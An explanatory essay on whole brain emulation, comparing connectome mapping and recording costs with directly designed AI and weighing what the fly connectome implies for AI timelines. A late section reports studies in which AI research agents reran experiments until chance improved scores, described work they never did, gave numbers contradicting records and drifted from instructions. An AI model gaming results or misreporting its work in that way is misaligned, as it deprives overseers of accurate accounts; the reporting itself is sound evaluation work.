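The argument depends on emulation requiring the kind of understanding that would also let researchers design other intelligent systems. If Hanson is correct, they could copy a brain by learning how every type of cell behaves, and still not know how the cortex learns. They might also understand only parts of the brain that are of little use for design. Knowing how the hypothalamus produces pulses of oxytocin, for example, would make a copy more accurate but would not help much with designing a learning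 algorithm.

Research on the fly partly supports Byrnes's view. Dasgupta and colleagues derived a useful search method from the fly's sense of smell without a map of its whole brain. A few lines of code can reproduce the basic rule by which flies learn to avoid odours, while nobody has yet emulated the fly itself. But neither the search method nor the learning rule comes close to general intelligence, and the algorithms of the human cortex may be much harder to discover. If researchers scanned entire human brains before they understood those algorithms, the scans would be ready when they did, and emulation might arrive at almost the same time as brain-like AI.

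## What would it take to go from a fly to a mouse and then a human?

Copying a human brain requires scanning one, whether or not we expect to understand it. The largest pieces of mouse and human brain that researchers have mapped in enough detail to see synapses are each about a cubic millimetre, and proofreaders haven't finished checking either one. Mapping a whole mouse brain may now be possible for a few hundred million dollars, but mapping a human brain would take an effort closer in scale to an industry. Finding out how the neurons behave will probably be harder than mapping them, because no known method can record every neuron in a mammal's brain.

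### Three brains compared

| | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 140,000 | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Synapses | about 50 million | roughly 200 billion | about 164 trillion in the neocortex alone |
| Brain volume | 0.04 mm³ | 420–460 mm³ | about 1.2 million mm³ |
| Neurons compared with the fly | 1 | 500 times | 600,000 times |
| Volume compared with the fly | 1 | 11,000 times | 30 million times |

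Most of these figures come from Zanichelli and colleagues. The mouse's synapse count is a rough extrapolation from one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, in which software detected 523 million synapses.

Brain volume rises much faster than the number of neurons because mammalian neurons are bigger and have longer branches. A mouse has about 20 times as much brain tissue per neuron as a fly, and a human has about 50 times as much as a fly. This makes mapping more expensive, since a microscope has to image all the tissue regardless of how many cells it contains.

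### Tracing the neurons

FlyWire's proofreaders spent 33 person-years on 139,255 neurons. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is just under half an hour per neuron. If the method stayed the same, the work might grow in line with the number of neurons or with the volume of tissue:

| If the work grows with | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Number of neurons | 17,000 person-years | 20 million person-years |
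| Volume of tissue | 360,000 person-years | 1 billion person-years |

*Scaling up connectomics*, the British research charity Wellcome's 2023 plan for mapping a mouse brain, estimates that this would take about 100,000 person-years. The true figure could be higher. Max Schons, who led the work on *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, writes in an essay for Asimov Press that one mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more, which would come to 1.4 million person-years for the whole brain.

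Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, adapts Wellcome's budget for mapping one mouse brain with electron microscopes:

| Stage | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging | up to $300 million | 5 years |
| Aligning the images and tracing neurons with software | about $800 million | 2 years |
| Proofreading | $7–21 billion | 7–15 years |

Proofreading accounts for roughly 85 to 95 per cent of the cost, assuming the software keeps making mistakes at the old rate. In 2025 Google Research released PATHFINDER, a tracing system trained on thousands of proofread neurons to recognise what real ones look like. Before joining two fragments, it scores how plausible the resulting cell would be, which avoids many errors that people used to correct. According to Schons, this reduces proofreading about 80-fold.

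If that held across a whole mouse brain, the work would fall from 100,000 person-years to 1,250, and its cost would fall to between $90 million and $260 million, about the same as the cost of imaging. A human brain would still take between 250,000 and 12 million person-years, so the software would have to improve by another factor of hundreds or thousands.

Testing these numbers on a whole brain is also a long way off. By January 2025, proofreaders had corrected the axons, or output fibres, of just over 1,700 of the roughly 120,000 neurons in the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. The human sample, which surgeons removed during an epilepsy operation, contains about 16,000 cells. The first release included 104 proofread cells, each of which had taken an expert more than three and a half hours to correct.

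### Slicing the tissue or swelling it

To map a mouse brain with electron microscopes, researchers would have to stain nearly a cubic centimetre of tissue evenly and then slice it without losing any. *The Mind of a Mouse*, a 2020 commentary by Abbott, Bock and colleagues, lists both among the technical hurdles. At 45 nanometres a slice, as in one of the fly maps, a centimetre of brain makes about 220,000 slices. Losing several in a row could make the thinnest neuron branches impossible to follow across the gap.

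Wellcome's plan for imaging a mouse brain needs 20 electron microscopes running for five years, or 100 microscope-years. A human brain is about 2,700 times larger, so imaging one at the same rate would take 270,000 microscope-years, or 27,000 machines running for a decade. Zanichelli and colleagues give a similar figure of 30,000 machines, and compare the required facilities to modern semiconductor plants.

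Current projects are much smaller. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) launched BRAIN CONNECTS, a $150 million programme of 11 projects. One of them, led by the Allen Institute, aims to image up to 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain in five years, using two microscopes with 91 electron beams each. That is 2 to 3 per cent of the brain, and imaging the whole brain in the same time would take 40 to 50 such microscopes. A separate $33 million project led by Harvard appears to have been affected by changes to NIH funding in early 2025, although the technical work continues. The programme is still inviting proposals, and NJIT's *BRAIN Initiative Connectivity across Scales (BRAIN CONNECTS)* lists deadlines in July 2026 and February 2027.

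Expansion microscopy, the method in davidad's proposal, uses a polymer gel to swell brain tissue so that light microscopes can image it. Light microscopes cannot separate details closer than about 200 nanometres, but if the tissue swells 16-fold in each direction, those 200 nanometres correspond to about 13 nanometres of the original brain. The drawback is that the tissue's volume increases about 4,000 times, so a mouse brain would fill 1.8 litres and a human brain nearly 5,000.

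The method is also slow at its finest resolution. One team took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. At that speed, a mouse brain would take about 330 microscope-years and a human brain about 890,000. Another light microscope collects data 56 times as fast and can image a whole mouse brain in a day per colour, but its images are too coarse for tracing every neuron. If someone combined its speed with the finer resolution, a mouse brain would take about six microscope-years and a human brain about 16,000. The faster microscope costs $175,000 to $250,000, so at that price the 16,000 needed to image a human brain in a year would cost $3–4 billion, which is a lot for neuroscience but not for a large industrial project.

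Expansion also allows the kind of protein labelling that davidad's plan requires, and one team has imaged more than 20 proteins in a single mouse specimen.

E11 Bio, the non-profit for which Payne wrote the roadmap, uses expansion microscopy to make proofreading easier. In its method, PRISM, viruses carry genes for 18 tag proteins into a living mouse's neurons, and each neuron makes a random subset of the proteins. Researchers then stain the tissue for each protein in turn. If two fragments far apart contain the same subset, they probably belong to the same cell.

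With 18 tags there are 2<sup>18</sup>, or 262,144, possible barcodes. If all were equally common, about 37 per cent of the neurons in a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex would share a barcode with another neuron in that volume. Shared barcodes are a problem only where the neurons' branches run close together. Each added tag doubles the number of barcodes, so 30 tags would give more than a billion.

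In December 2024 Payne predicted that PRISM could produce a whole mouse connectome within five years, at a hundredth of the cost of earlier methods. The plan was to increase the volume imaged about tenfold each year. E11 Bio released the technology in October 2025, several months late, with a demonstration on about 0.01 cubic millimetres of mouse hippocampus. The barcodes made automatic tracing eight times as accurate as a single colour did, but E11 Bio's *Scalable brain circuit mapping for transformative neuroscience* describes reconstructing a "sparse set of neurons", so most of the cells in that volume remain untraced. A whole mouse brain is 44,000 times larger than the sample. Tenfold annual growth from October 2025 would reach that size in the first half of 2030, slightly behind schedule, but E11 Bio has not yet shown that it can sustain that pace.

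PRISM is much less promising for people, because only living neurons can make the tags. Someone would have to infect nearly every neuron in a living person's brain with the viruses. A human map would probably have to rely on better tracing software instead.

The images also take up a lot of storage. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, 500 cubic millimetres of mouse brain contain 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> voxels, or three-dimensional pixels. At two bytes each, that is a billion gigabytes, and a human brain would need about 2,400 times as much. Payne estimates that storing the raw images of one mouse brain in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion. Compression can shrink such images up to 128-fold without harming the tracing. Researchers could also delete the raw images once software had processed them, but they would have to be confident in the software because they could no longer check its results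 against the images.

### Recording a living mammal's brain

An emulation also needs recordings of living neurons. In mice, microscopes can record up to a million neurons at once, a little over 1 per cent of the brain, measuring each about twice a second. To capture the spikes of all 70 million neurons, Schons assumes 200 measurements per neuron per second. That makes 14 billion measurements per second, 7,000 times the current 2 million.

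Recording capacity has grown roughly fivefold per decade since the 1980s. At that rate, closing the gap would take about 55 years. But light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can follow single cells only about 1 to 1.5 millimetres deep. Zanichelli and colleagues foresee no technology that could record the whole mouse brain at the necessary speed.

The optical methods can't be used in people because they require genetically modified neurons and invasive surgery. Researchers have used fine silicon probes during brain operations to record up to about 100 neurons at once, typically for 10 to 20 minutes. Even this is difficult because the brain moves with each heartbeat and breath. Neuralink's implant has stayed in some patients for well over a year, but it has only 1,024 electrodes. Recording every neuron in a human brain may therefore never be possible.

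### Fitting the neuron models

If researchers cannot record most of the neurons, they will have to predict what those neurons do from their shape, connections and molecules, which they can measure in dead tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues propose learning how to predict activity from structure in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and then applying the method to mammals.

The first suitable data come from a larval zebrafish. Researchers from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded about 70,000 of its neurons during various tasks, then scanned the same brain with an electron microscope. This took hundreds of attempts and has cost more than $10 million since 2019, though later datasets should be cheaper. Researchers can use the data to test whether a model can predict a neuron's activity from its structure in one fish. The same relationship may not hold in a mouse or a person,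 because mammals have cell types and brain regions that fish lack.

Schons estimates that even a simple model neuron has between 100 and 10,000 unknown values, so a mouse model could have up to 700 billion and a human model up to 860 trillion. Lappalainen and colleagues kept the number manageable in their model of the fly's visual system partly by giving all neurons of the same type the same properties. A similar shortcut might work in mammals if neurons of one type behave alike, but the cortex has less repetitive wiring than the fly's eye, and much of what it does depends on what the animal has learned. A model would also need rules for how connections between neurons change with experience.

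Without a wiring diagram, researchers can still fit a model to recordings of neural activity. One team trained an artificial network on 900 minutes of activity from the visual cortex of mice watching films. The network could predict how neurons would respond to new films, and they could adapt it to another mouse by retraining only its input and output stages. But its internal connections are not copied from the mouse's brain, so it is a simulation rather than an emulation.

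### Why more computing power is not enough

The Blue Brain Project began in Switzerland in 2005, when neuroscientists had mapped very little mammalian wiring. Its founder, Henry Markram, said in 2009 that building a human brain in a computer would be possible within ten years. The project's most significant recent model covers part of a rat's cortex and has 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses.

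The project had no connectome. It filled the model with computer-generated neurons, assumed that they connected where their branches came close, and removed connections until the density of synapses matched experimental measurements. The model's activity resembled that of a living rat in several tests, but Zanichelli and colleagues point out that different settings could have produced similar activity. Real neurons may also form connections by rules that proximity does not capture.

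Markram also helped launch the European Union's Human Brain Project, which ran from 2013 to 2023 and cost about €600 million. It produced brain atlases and simulation software, but no emulation of a human brain.

Computers have since become powerful enough to run models of the right size. In November 2025 Japanese and American researchers used the supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a mouse's whole cortex, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. They too had to estimate much of the wiring, because nobody has mapped all of it. Japanese researchers had earlier simulated the human cerebellum with 68 billion neurons. Their simulation ran 578 times slower than a real brain, and they tested it on a single eye-movement reflex.

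A simulation at Fudan University in China had 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain, and ran on about 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs). Its wiring was based on scans of one researcher's brain. The structural scan divided the brain into cubes 3 millimetres across, each containing nearly 2 million neurons on average, so the team had to guess how individual neurons connect. The model also had only about 600 synapses per neuron, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. After tuning, its activity correlated at 0.75 with real scans across the cortex. This shows that the model reproduced broad patterns of activity, but is little evidence that it reproduced the activity of single neurons.

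That model ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, mainly because its GPUs spent most of their time waiting for data from each other. When a simulated neuron fires, the news has to reach all its partners, and many of them are on other chips. Memory is the other limit, as the requirements for running a brain model in real time suggest:

| | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 1–2 terabytes | 1,000–3,000 terabytes |
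| Calculations per second | 5–10 × 10<sup>15</sup> | about 10<sup>19</sup> |
| GPUs, with very simple neurons | about 20 | about 20,000 |

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar estimate for a more detailed model. It counts in H100s, a type of Nvidia chip widely used for AI:

1. Each neuron has five compartments, and the whole brain needs 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> calculations per second. An H100 can do 6.7 × 10<sup>13</sup> of the right kind, so this takes about 200,000 chips.
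2. The simplest program reads and updates every synapse 10,000 times a second. The chips cannot move data that fast, which raises the number to between 400,000 and a million.
3. Neurons in the cortex fire only about one to five times a second. A program that updates a synapse only when a spike arrives would run 10 to 50 times faster.
4. The chips then mainly have to hold the synapses' data, which takes 3,000 to 5,000 terabytes. The memo concludes that one emulation needs the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s.

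The lower end looks optimistic, because 3,000 terabytes would fill 37,500 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Using many fewer would require compressing the data. The AI model Claude wrote most of the appendices behind these figures, and the memo describes them as rough. The emulation would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour at current rental prices and could run up to about five times as fast as a person thinks.

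Even so, the hardware already exists. The memo estimates that the world's stock of AI chips will equal 40 million H100s by the end of 2026, about 2,000 times its central estimate of what one emulation would need. A company with that many chips still could not emulate a mouse, because it would not know which wiring and neuron properties to put into the model. Zanichelli and colleagues name the lack of experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms, as the main barrier.

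### Dates and budgets

Forecasts for when this will happen differ by decades, partly because they predict different achievements. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years. TBPN Digest's *Dr. Alex Wissner-Gross on the first multi-behavior fruit fly brain upload* (2026) summarizes an interview in which Eon's co-founder said "mind migration to the cloud" is five to ten years away. Schons's forecasts are much more cautious, and Payne's and Wellcome's cover only brain mapping.

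| Source | Goal | Date | Cost | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | Mouse connectome | By the end of 2029 | A hundredth of earlier estimates | A map of the wiring, with some molecular labels |
| Wellcome | Mouse connectome | 2033–2038 | Over $7 billion with 2023 methods | A map of the wiring |
| Schons | Emulation of a fly or larval fish | 2029–2034 | About $100 million | An accurate model, well tested against the animal |
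| Schons | Mouse emulation | 2030s, or ten years later | About $1 billion, or ten times more | A "convincing" model of a typical mouse |
| Schons | Human emulation | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later | Tens of billions of dollars, or ten times more | A model of a typical human brain, without any one person's memories |
| The Decoder, on Eon | Mouse emulation | 2028 | Not given | Unclear, since Eon called a fly that cannot learn an upload |
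| TBPN Digest, on Eon | Moving human minds into computers | 2031–2036 | Not given | Presumably a copy of a particular person |

Eon's date for the mouse is very hard to reconcile with the state of the field. BRAIN CONNECTS aims to scan about 3 per cent of a mouse brain by 2028. Unless Eon can map the other 97 per cent much faster than anyone else, it will have to invent most of the wiring, as the Blue Brain Project did. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, co-written by Eon's Philip Shiu, describes mouse emulation as still at the proof-of-concept stage.

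Schons's dates are more credible because they have wide margins and depend on someone first emulating a smaller animal. But the human budget assumes that costs will keep falling. Schons extrapolates from current prices that a first human connectome would cost about $100 billion, not including recording or modelling. To map a human brain for $1 billion, researchers would have to cut the cost to about one cent per neuron. Mapping now costs about $100 per neuron in small animals, and proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron in rodents. Schons also doubts that AI will speed up the whole process as much as some people expect, since much of the work is handling tissue and waiting for chemical reactions.

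Even the human emulations forecast for the 2040s may be more limited than they sound. The memo on LessWrong notes that expert forecasts of human emulation generally mean simulating a brain for a few seconds, which is too short to show whether it can learn. Schons expects the first human model to combine data from many people, because no single brain will provide enough. Copying a particular person would require much more data from that person's own brain, and Schons gives no date for that.

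## How do brain-based approaches compare with designing algorithms directly?

AI built from directly designed algorithms can do far more than brain-based approaches. In November 2026, a mathematician working with an AI model proved the Riemann hypothesis, while the best simulated flies can barely learn to avoid a smell. But AI systems learn from far more data than people do, and they still struggle with long, open-ended research. Some researchers suspect that brains have something AI developers have overlooked.

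### What each route needs

| | Emulation | Reverse engineering | Algorithm-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| What researchers must know | Every neuron's connections and properties, and how they change | What a circuit computes and why that works | How to measure success, and how to train a system to improve at it |
| What it has produced | Partial simulations of worms and flies | Individual methods, such as the search method based on the fly's sense of smell | Systems that write software and prove theorems |
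| What money buys | Maps, recordings and computers | Experiments | Computing power, data and more attempts |
| How it can fail | The model fits its tests but behaves wrongly elsewhere | Researchers misread the circuit, or its trick is of little use in a computer | The system scores well without being able to do the job the score stands for |

More funding helps the algorithm-first approach most directly. Developers can train a similar design with more computing power, find out fairly soon whether it improved, and sell the result to pay for the next one. Emulation produces fewer useful results before it is complete, because a map of half a human brain would not provide half of a person's abilities. In reverse engineering, more experiments make a discovery more likely, but nobody knows how many it will take.

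Mapping could still get much cheaper. Marblestone told Patel that the first human genome cost about $3 billion, and that the price then fell roughly a millionfold in ten years because companies competed to find new methods. He hopes that light microscopes will cut the cost of connectomes in a similar way. But emulation also requires recordings of living neurons, and there is no sign of a comparable breakthrough in recording.

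### What AI owes to neuroscience

AI researchers have borrowed from neuroscience, though less often than the term "neural network" suggests. The clearest case is the convolutional network, which was the standard design for recognising images for years. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found neurons in the cat's visual cortex that respond to an edge in one small part of the view, and others that respond to the same edge anywhere in a wider area. In 1980, Kunihiko Fukushima built an artificial network with two kinds of layer that matched these two kinds of neuron. Yann LeCun and others later trained similar networks with backpropagation.

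Such a network applies the same small filter everywhere in an image. If a row of pixels has brightness 0, 0, 5, 5, 5, and the filter subtracts each pixel from the one to its right, the result is 0, 5, 0, 0, where the 5 marks the edge. If the edge moves one pixel to the right, the result is 0, 0, 5, 0, so the filter finds it again without further training. Engineers added this sharing of weights, which a real visual cortex lacks because each neuron has its own synapses and cannot copy another's weights.

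Neuroscience later borrowed from AI as well. Convolutional networks trained on ordinary photographs predicted activity in the brain's visual system better than other models in neuroscience did. Marblestone points to a scoring system from Jim DiCarlo's laboratory that measures how well models predict this activity, and says neuroscience doesn't necessarily have a better model.

Temporal-difference learning, a method of learning to predict rewards, came from computer science. Richard Sutton published it in 1988, drawing partly on psychologists' theories of how animals learn but not on recordings of neurons. It works by comparing each prediction with the next one:

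δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

V(now) ← V(now) + αδ

V is the total reward the learner expects from a situation, r is the reward that has just arrived, γ sets the weight of later rewards, and α is the learning rate. The prediction error, δ, is positive when things go better than expected. Suppose a monkey hears a tone at an unpredictable moment and then gets a drop of juice worth 1. Let γ be 1 and α be 0.5.

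| Trial | Error at the tone | Error at the juice | Value of the tone afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| After many trials | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Juice withheld | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |

In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys and found much the same pattern. The neurons fired when juice came unexpectedly, then began firing at the signal that predicted it, and fired less than usual when the expected juice didn't come. Peter Dayan and others recognised Sutton's equation in these results, which gave neuroscientists a theory of dopamine and AI researchers some assurance that the method was sensible.

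Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, take little from neuroscience beyond the basic idea of an artificial neuron. Researchers at Google introduced them in 2017 for translation. In a transformer, each word's representation draws directly on those of other words in the text, and the network learns which ones to use. The design was attractive partly because it could process a whole passage in parallel, which suits GPUs.

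Developers have even left out methods that brains seem to use. When Patel interviewed Marblestone, the usual way to train a language model to reason was to strengthen every step of a solution that reached the right answer, including wrong turns. A value function like V could instead judge each step separately. Marblestone called the simpler method "really dumb" in concept and was amazed that it worked so well. The method's success is fairly strong evidence that an AI system can become very capable without resembling a brain.

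### What the routes can do now

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best score was about 5 per cent. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, according to the Chinese news report *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分* (李, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* specifies that this was on the revised version of the test. Later that month, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026) reported that the model had solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved.

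The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread out, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof made with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, estimates that this is more Lean code than people have ever written. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof after several independent programs had checked it.

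People still contributed a lot. Alpöge spent months guiding Claude, according to a Quanta Magazine report cited in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). The same report contrasts this with 377 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

The best brain models do very different things from directly designed algorithms. They predict which neurons make a fly extend its mouthparts, or how a mouse's visual cortex will respond to a new film. Simulated flies can find a smell when a hand-written rule steers them, and can learn to avoid it after punishment. The closest result to mathematics is from the network with a fly's wiring, which learned to add whole numbers but got 7 per cent of new sums wrong.

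That comparison is a little unfair, since a perfect emulation of a fly couldn't do mathematics either. But brain emulation is still a long way off, since nobody has yet emulated even a fly.

### The case that something is missing

Patel asked Marblestone why language models have only a small fraction of a person's abilities despite training on far more data than any person receives. The models have improved a great deal since that conversation, but they still learn from vastly more text than a child does. Marblestone doesn't claim to know why people need so little data, but suspects that AI researchers have paid too little attention to what brains are trained to do.

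Every learning system needs a measure of how well it is doing. In machine learning this is usually a simple formula, called a loss function or, when higher is better, a reward function. For example, in its first stage of training, a language model is scored on how well it predicts the next piece of text. Marblestone suspects that evolution built many specific functions, which train different parts of the brain and switch on at different ages. Together they would act as a curriculum, guiding a child towards whatever is most useful to learn next.

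The idea relies heavily on Byrnes's division of the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts with very little knowledge and builds a model of the world from experience. The steering subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly built in. It produces innate reactions such as flinching, and it supplies rewards and punishments that train the learning subsystem. It also processes some sensory input itself. For example, the superior colliculus, a visual area outside the cortex, can detect faces and threats without learning what they look like.

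People feel fear, pride and shame about things that did not exist when these emotions evolved. Marblestone's example is the embarrassment of explaining Yann LeCun's theory badly on a podcast while imagining that LeCun is listening. The genome contains nothing about LeCun or podcasts, so how does an innate sense of shame become attached to them?

Byrnes's answer is that parts of the brain, such as areas of the amygdala, learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. Suppose that a child sees something small and dark skittering towards her while someone shouts "spider!". Her steering subsystem reacts to the movement and makes her flinch. A predictor then adjusts its weights:

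P = Σ w<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>

Δw<sub>i</sub> = α(F − P)x<sub>i</sub>

P is the predicted flinch, F is the actual one, and x<sub>i</sub> is 1 if feature i of the scene is present and 0 otherwise. Suppose α is 0.5 and all the weights start at zero. When the skittering shape and the word "spider" are first present together, P is 0 because the weights are zero, and F is 1 because she flinches, so both weights rise to 0.5. The next time she hears the word alone, P is 0.5 and she feels some of the alarm, although her steering subsystem has no representation of words. As her model of the world grows, the same predictor can respond to a book about spiders or a cellar that probably contains some.

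If the steering subsystem can use these predictions when it calculates rewards, a few crude instincts could develop into complex motives. The child could come to care what her teacher thinks, and then learn from the teacher much faster than by trial and error. Marblestone mentions eye contact as another such instinct, which helps infants notice whom to learn from and what that person is attending to.

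The theory also helps explain how the genome can guide the building of a human brain when it can hold only about a millionth of the information needed to list the brain's synapses. Patel points out that a reward function can be written in one line of computer code. A thousand such lines would take up very little space, and beyond those the genome would need only a compact recipe for the learning subsystem.

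Some physical evidence comes from Fei Chen, Evan Macosko and others, who have catalogued the types of cell in different parts of the mouse brain and found many more in the regions that Byrnes assigns to steering than in the cortex. Marblestone thinks we should expect this if the steering subsystem is innate. For evolution to connect two particular neurons without learning, they probably need distinctive molecules to recognise each other. The cortex can repeat much the same components because experience does most of the fine adjustment.

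This evidence fits the theory but doesn't establish it. The hypothalamus also controls hunger, body temperature and hormones, so it would need many kinds of cell even if none of them were involved in learning. Marblestone acknowledges that nobody knows how most of these cells connect or what they do, and that it is hard to say what the next experiment should be. One experiment could map the steering regions of several mammals with different social instincts. If the species differed much more in those regions than in the cortex, the theory would look considerably stronger.

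The fly offers modest support. Marblestone compares its mushroom body to one of Byrnes's predictors, because particular dopamine signals train particular neurons to link a smell with food or harm. In Liu's model of the mushroom body, learning depended much more on the dopamine connections, which deliver the teaching signal, than on the inputs to the Kenyon cells.

### How well does the case hold up?

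An AI system can acquire at least some human abilities without human reward functions, provided it has enough data. Language models, which Marblestone brings up, are the most obvious example. They learned language without eye contact, friends or any wish to impress a teacher. Marblestone adds that Byrnes thinks a machine would need far fewer innate drives to be intelligent than to have human-like ethics. If Byrnes is right, studying the steering subsystem would do more to make AI safe than to make it capable.

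Language models do, however, train on far more language than people hear. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the early teens, whereas Meta trained its 2024 Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion word fragments, or roughly 100,000 times as many words. The comparison leaves out everything the child sees and touches, and the model learns about more subjects and languages than any person could. Even if we allow for this, people seem to learn much more from each sentence.

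It is less clear that trained models are slow to learn something new. ARC-AGI-3 puts a system into unfamiliar games without instructions, so it has to work out the rules by playing. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent when connected to the games through the organisers' standard software and 99.9 per cent through an adapter for the model's provider. Either score is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI can learn only from enormous numbers of examples. Why the first round of training takes so much data remains unexplained.

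People also keep learning throughout their lives. Developers usually fix a language model's weights after training, so in use it resembles the frozen-weight models of the fly. It can keep new information in the text it is working on, but this does not change its weights. Experiments with long projects suggest that fixed weights may be a handicap, although none tests continual learning directly.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes one such experiment, in which AI agents were given the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model Claude Opus 4.8, and further credit for running experiments. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then reviewed what the agents wrote. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers firmly rejected both of the agents' papers,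 scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' initial ideas resembled the original authors'. But they tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets, treated the failures as real findings, and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that human reviewers later found, but the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They also drifted from explicit instructions about how long to explore and how long the paper should be. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways on one of the questions.

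In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a similar result at Epoch AI. They asked two models to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper that the models had not seen. The best attempt achieved 15 per cent of that method's gains after an adjustment for its slower training. Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, although they acknowledged in their notes that this was misleading. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) evaluates 135 follow-ups that nine AI agents wrote to scientific papers. None met all the conditions set by the scientists who had proposed the topics, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agents had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the records.

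In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and on open-ended ones. Training probably explains much of it. When software can check an answer, developers can train a model against the checker for as long as they can afford. Marblestone expected this to work well for mathematical proofs, because the proof checker Lean supplies a nearly perfect reward signal, and wondered whether it might even produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Lean provides no such signal for open-ended tasks such as deciding which research questions are worth asking.

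Agents do not always do better on work that is easier to check. Code is usually easier to check than research, but *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI figures in which agents completed, without human help, 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. The same agents failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models. The experiments also lack a good human comparison. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the original researchers had worked on their questions for months, and most people could not have written an acceptable paper in six days either. Newer models have come out since, and Owen and Bye call recent progress "exceptionally fast".

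These failures look like what Marblestone's thesis would predict. A researcher who is curious, hates wasting a week and worries about looking foolish has reasons to abandon a dead end, and the agents apparently lacked those reasons. But the failures fit equally well with a simpler explanation, that developers have not yet found a good way to score open-ended work. Both explanations place the problem in the training signal, but they differ over whether researchers need to study brains to fix it, and the experiments so far do not help us choose between them. If developers found a way to reward good judgement without help from neuroscience, the brain-based route would have contributed nothing, even if Marblestone was right about what was missing.

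### Training AI on brain recordings

Researchers can also train AI on recordings of brain activity, which doesn't require copying or understanding the brain. Marblestone traces the idea to a blog post by the writer Gwern. An image classifier normally learns from labels such as "cat" and "dog". With 1,000 possible labels, each one carries at most about 10 bits of information. Recording 1,000 neurons in an animal looking at the same picture adds 1,000 more numbers, though they are noisy and the information in them overlaps.

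The training then has two goals:

total loss = label loss + λ × brain loss

The label loss is high when the network gets the category wrong, and the brain loss is high when its internal activity doesn't match the recordings. λ sets how much the match counts. For example, suppose neurons respond to two pictures with a similarity of 0.6, but the network's representations of them have a similarity of only 0.2. The brain loss for this pair might be (0.6 − 0.2)<sup>2</sup> = 0.16, and training would push the two representations closer together. Researchers hope the network will pick up distinctions that matter to an animal but that the labels leave out.

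In 2019 Zhe Li, Andreas Tolias and colleagues tried this with recordings from the visual cortex of mice. Their network classified clear pictures about as well as one trained only on labels, and did substantially better on noisy ones. It was also harder to fool with adversarial examples, which are pictures altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. Joel Dapello and colleagues instead placed a model of the first visual area of the cortex in front of an ordinary image network, which also made the network harder to fool.

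These improvements in reliability are useful but small compared with what AI has gained from more computing power and data, and they concern vision rather than reasoning. Recordings from a mouse's visual cortex may also be of little use for building a system that must plan a research project. Recordings from people would be more relevant, but detailed ones are rare and brain scans are coarse.

Cost is the other obstacle, since brain recordings are more expensive than labelled pictures. Marblestone told Patel that if every iPhone were also a brain scanner, developers would already be training AI on brain signals.

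## What does the fly connectome imply about AI timelines?

The fly connectome is very weak evidence about when human-level AI will arrive. An optimist might argue that human-level AI by emulation is near because researchers have mapped a fly's brain, while a pessimist might argue that human-level AI is far away because nobody can explain even a fly's brain. Each argument relies on an unstated premise, and the evidence counts against both premises.

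### "Researchers have mapped a fly, so human-level AI is near"

The case for reaching human-level AI by copying a brain has four premises. They are that wiring determines behaviour, that the method scales to humans, that the copy can learn, and that emulation arrives before other kinds of AI. The fly connectome helps mostly with the first, which leaves the other three as obstacles. If each premise has an even chance of being true given the ones before it, the probability that all four are true is 0.5<sup>4</sup>, or about 6 per cent. Even odds are generous for the last premise, since the more credible forecasts put human emulation in the mid-2040s at the earliest.

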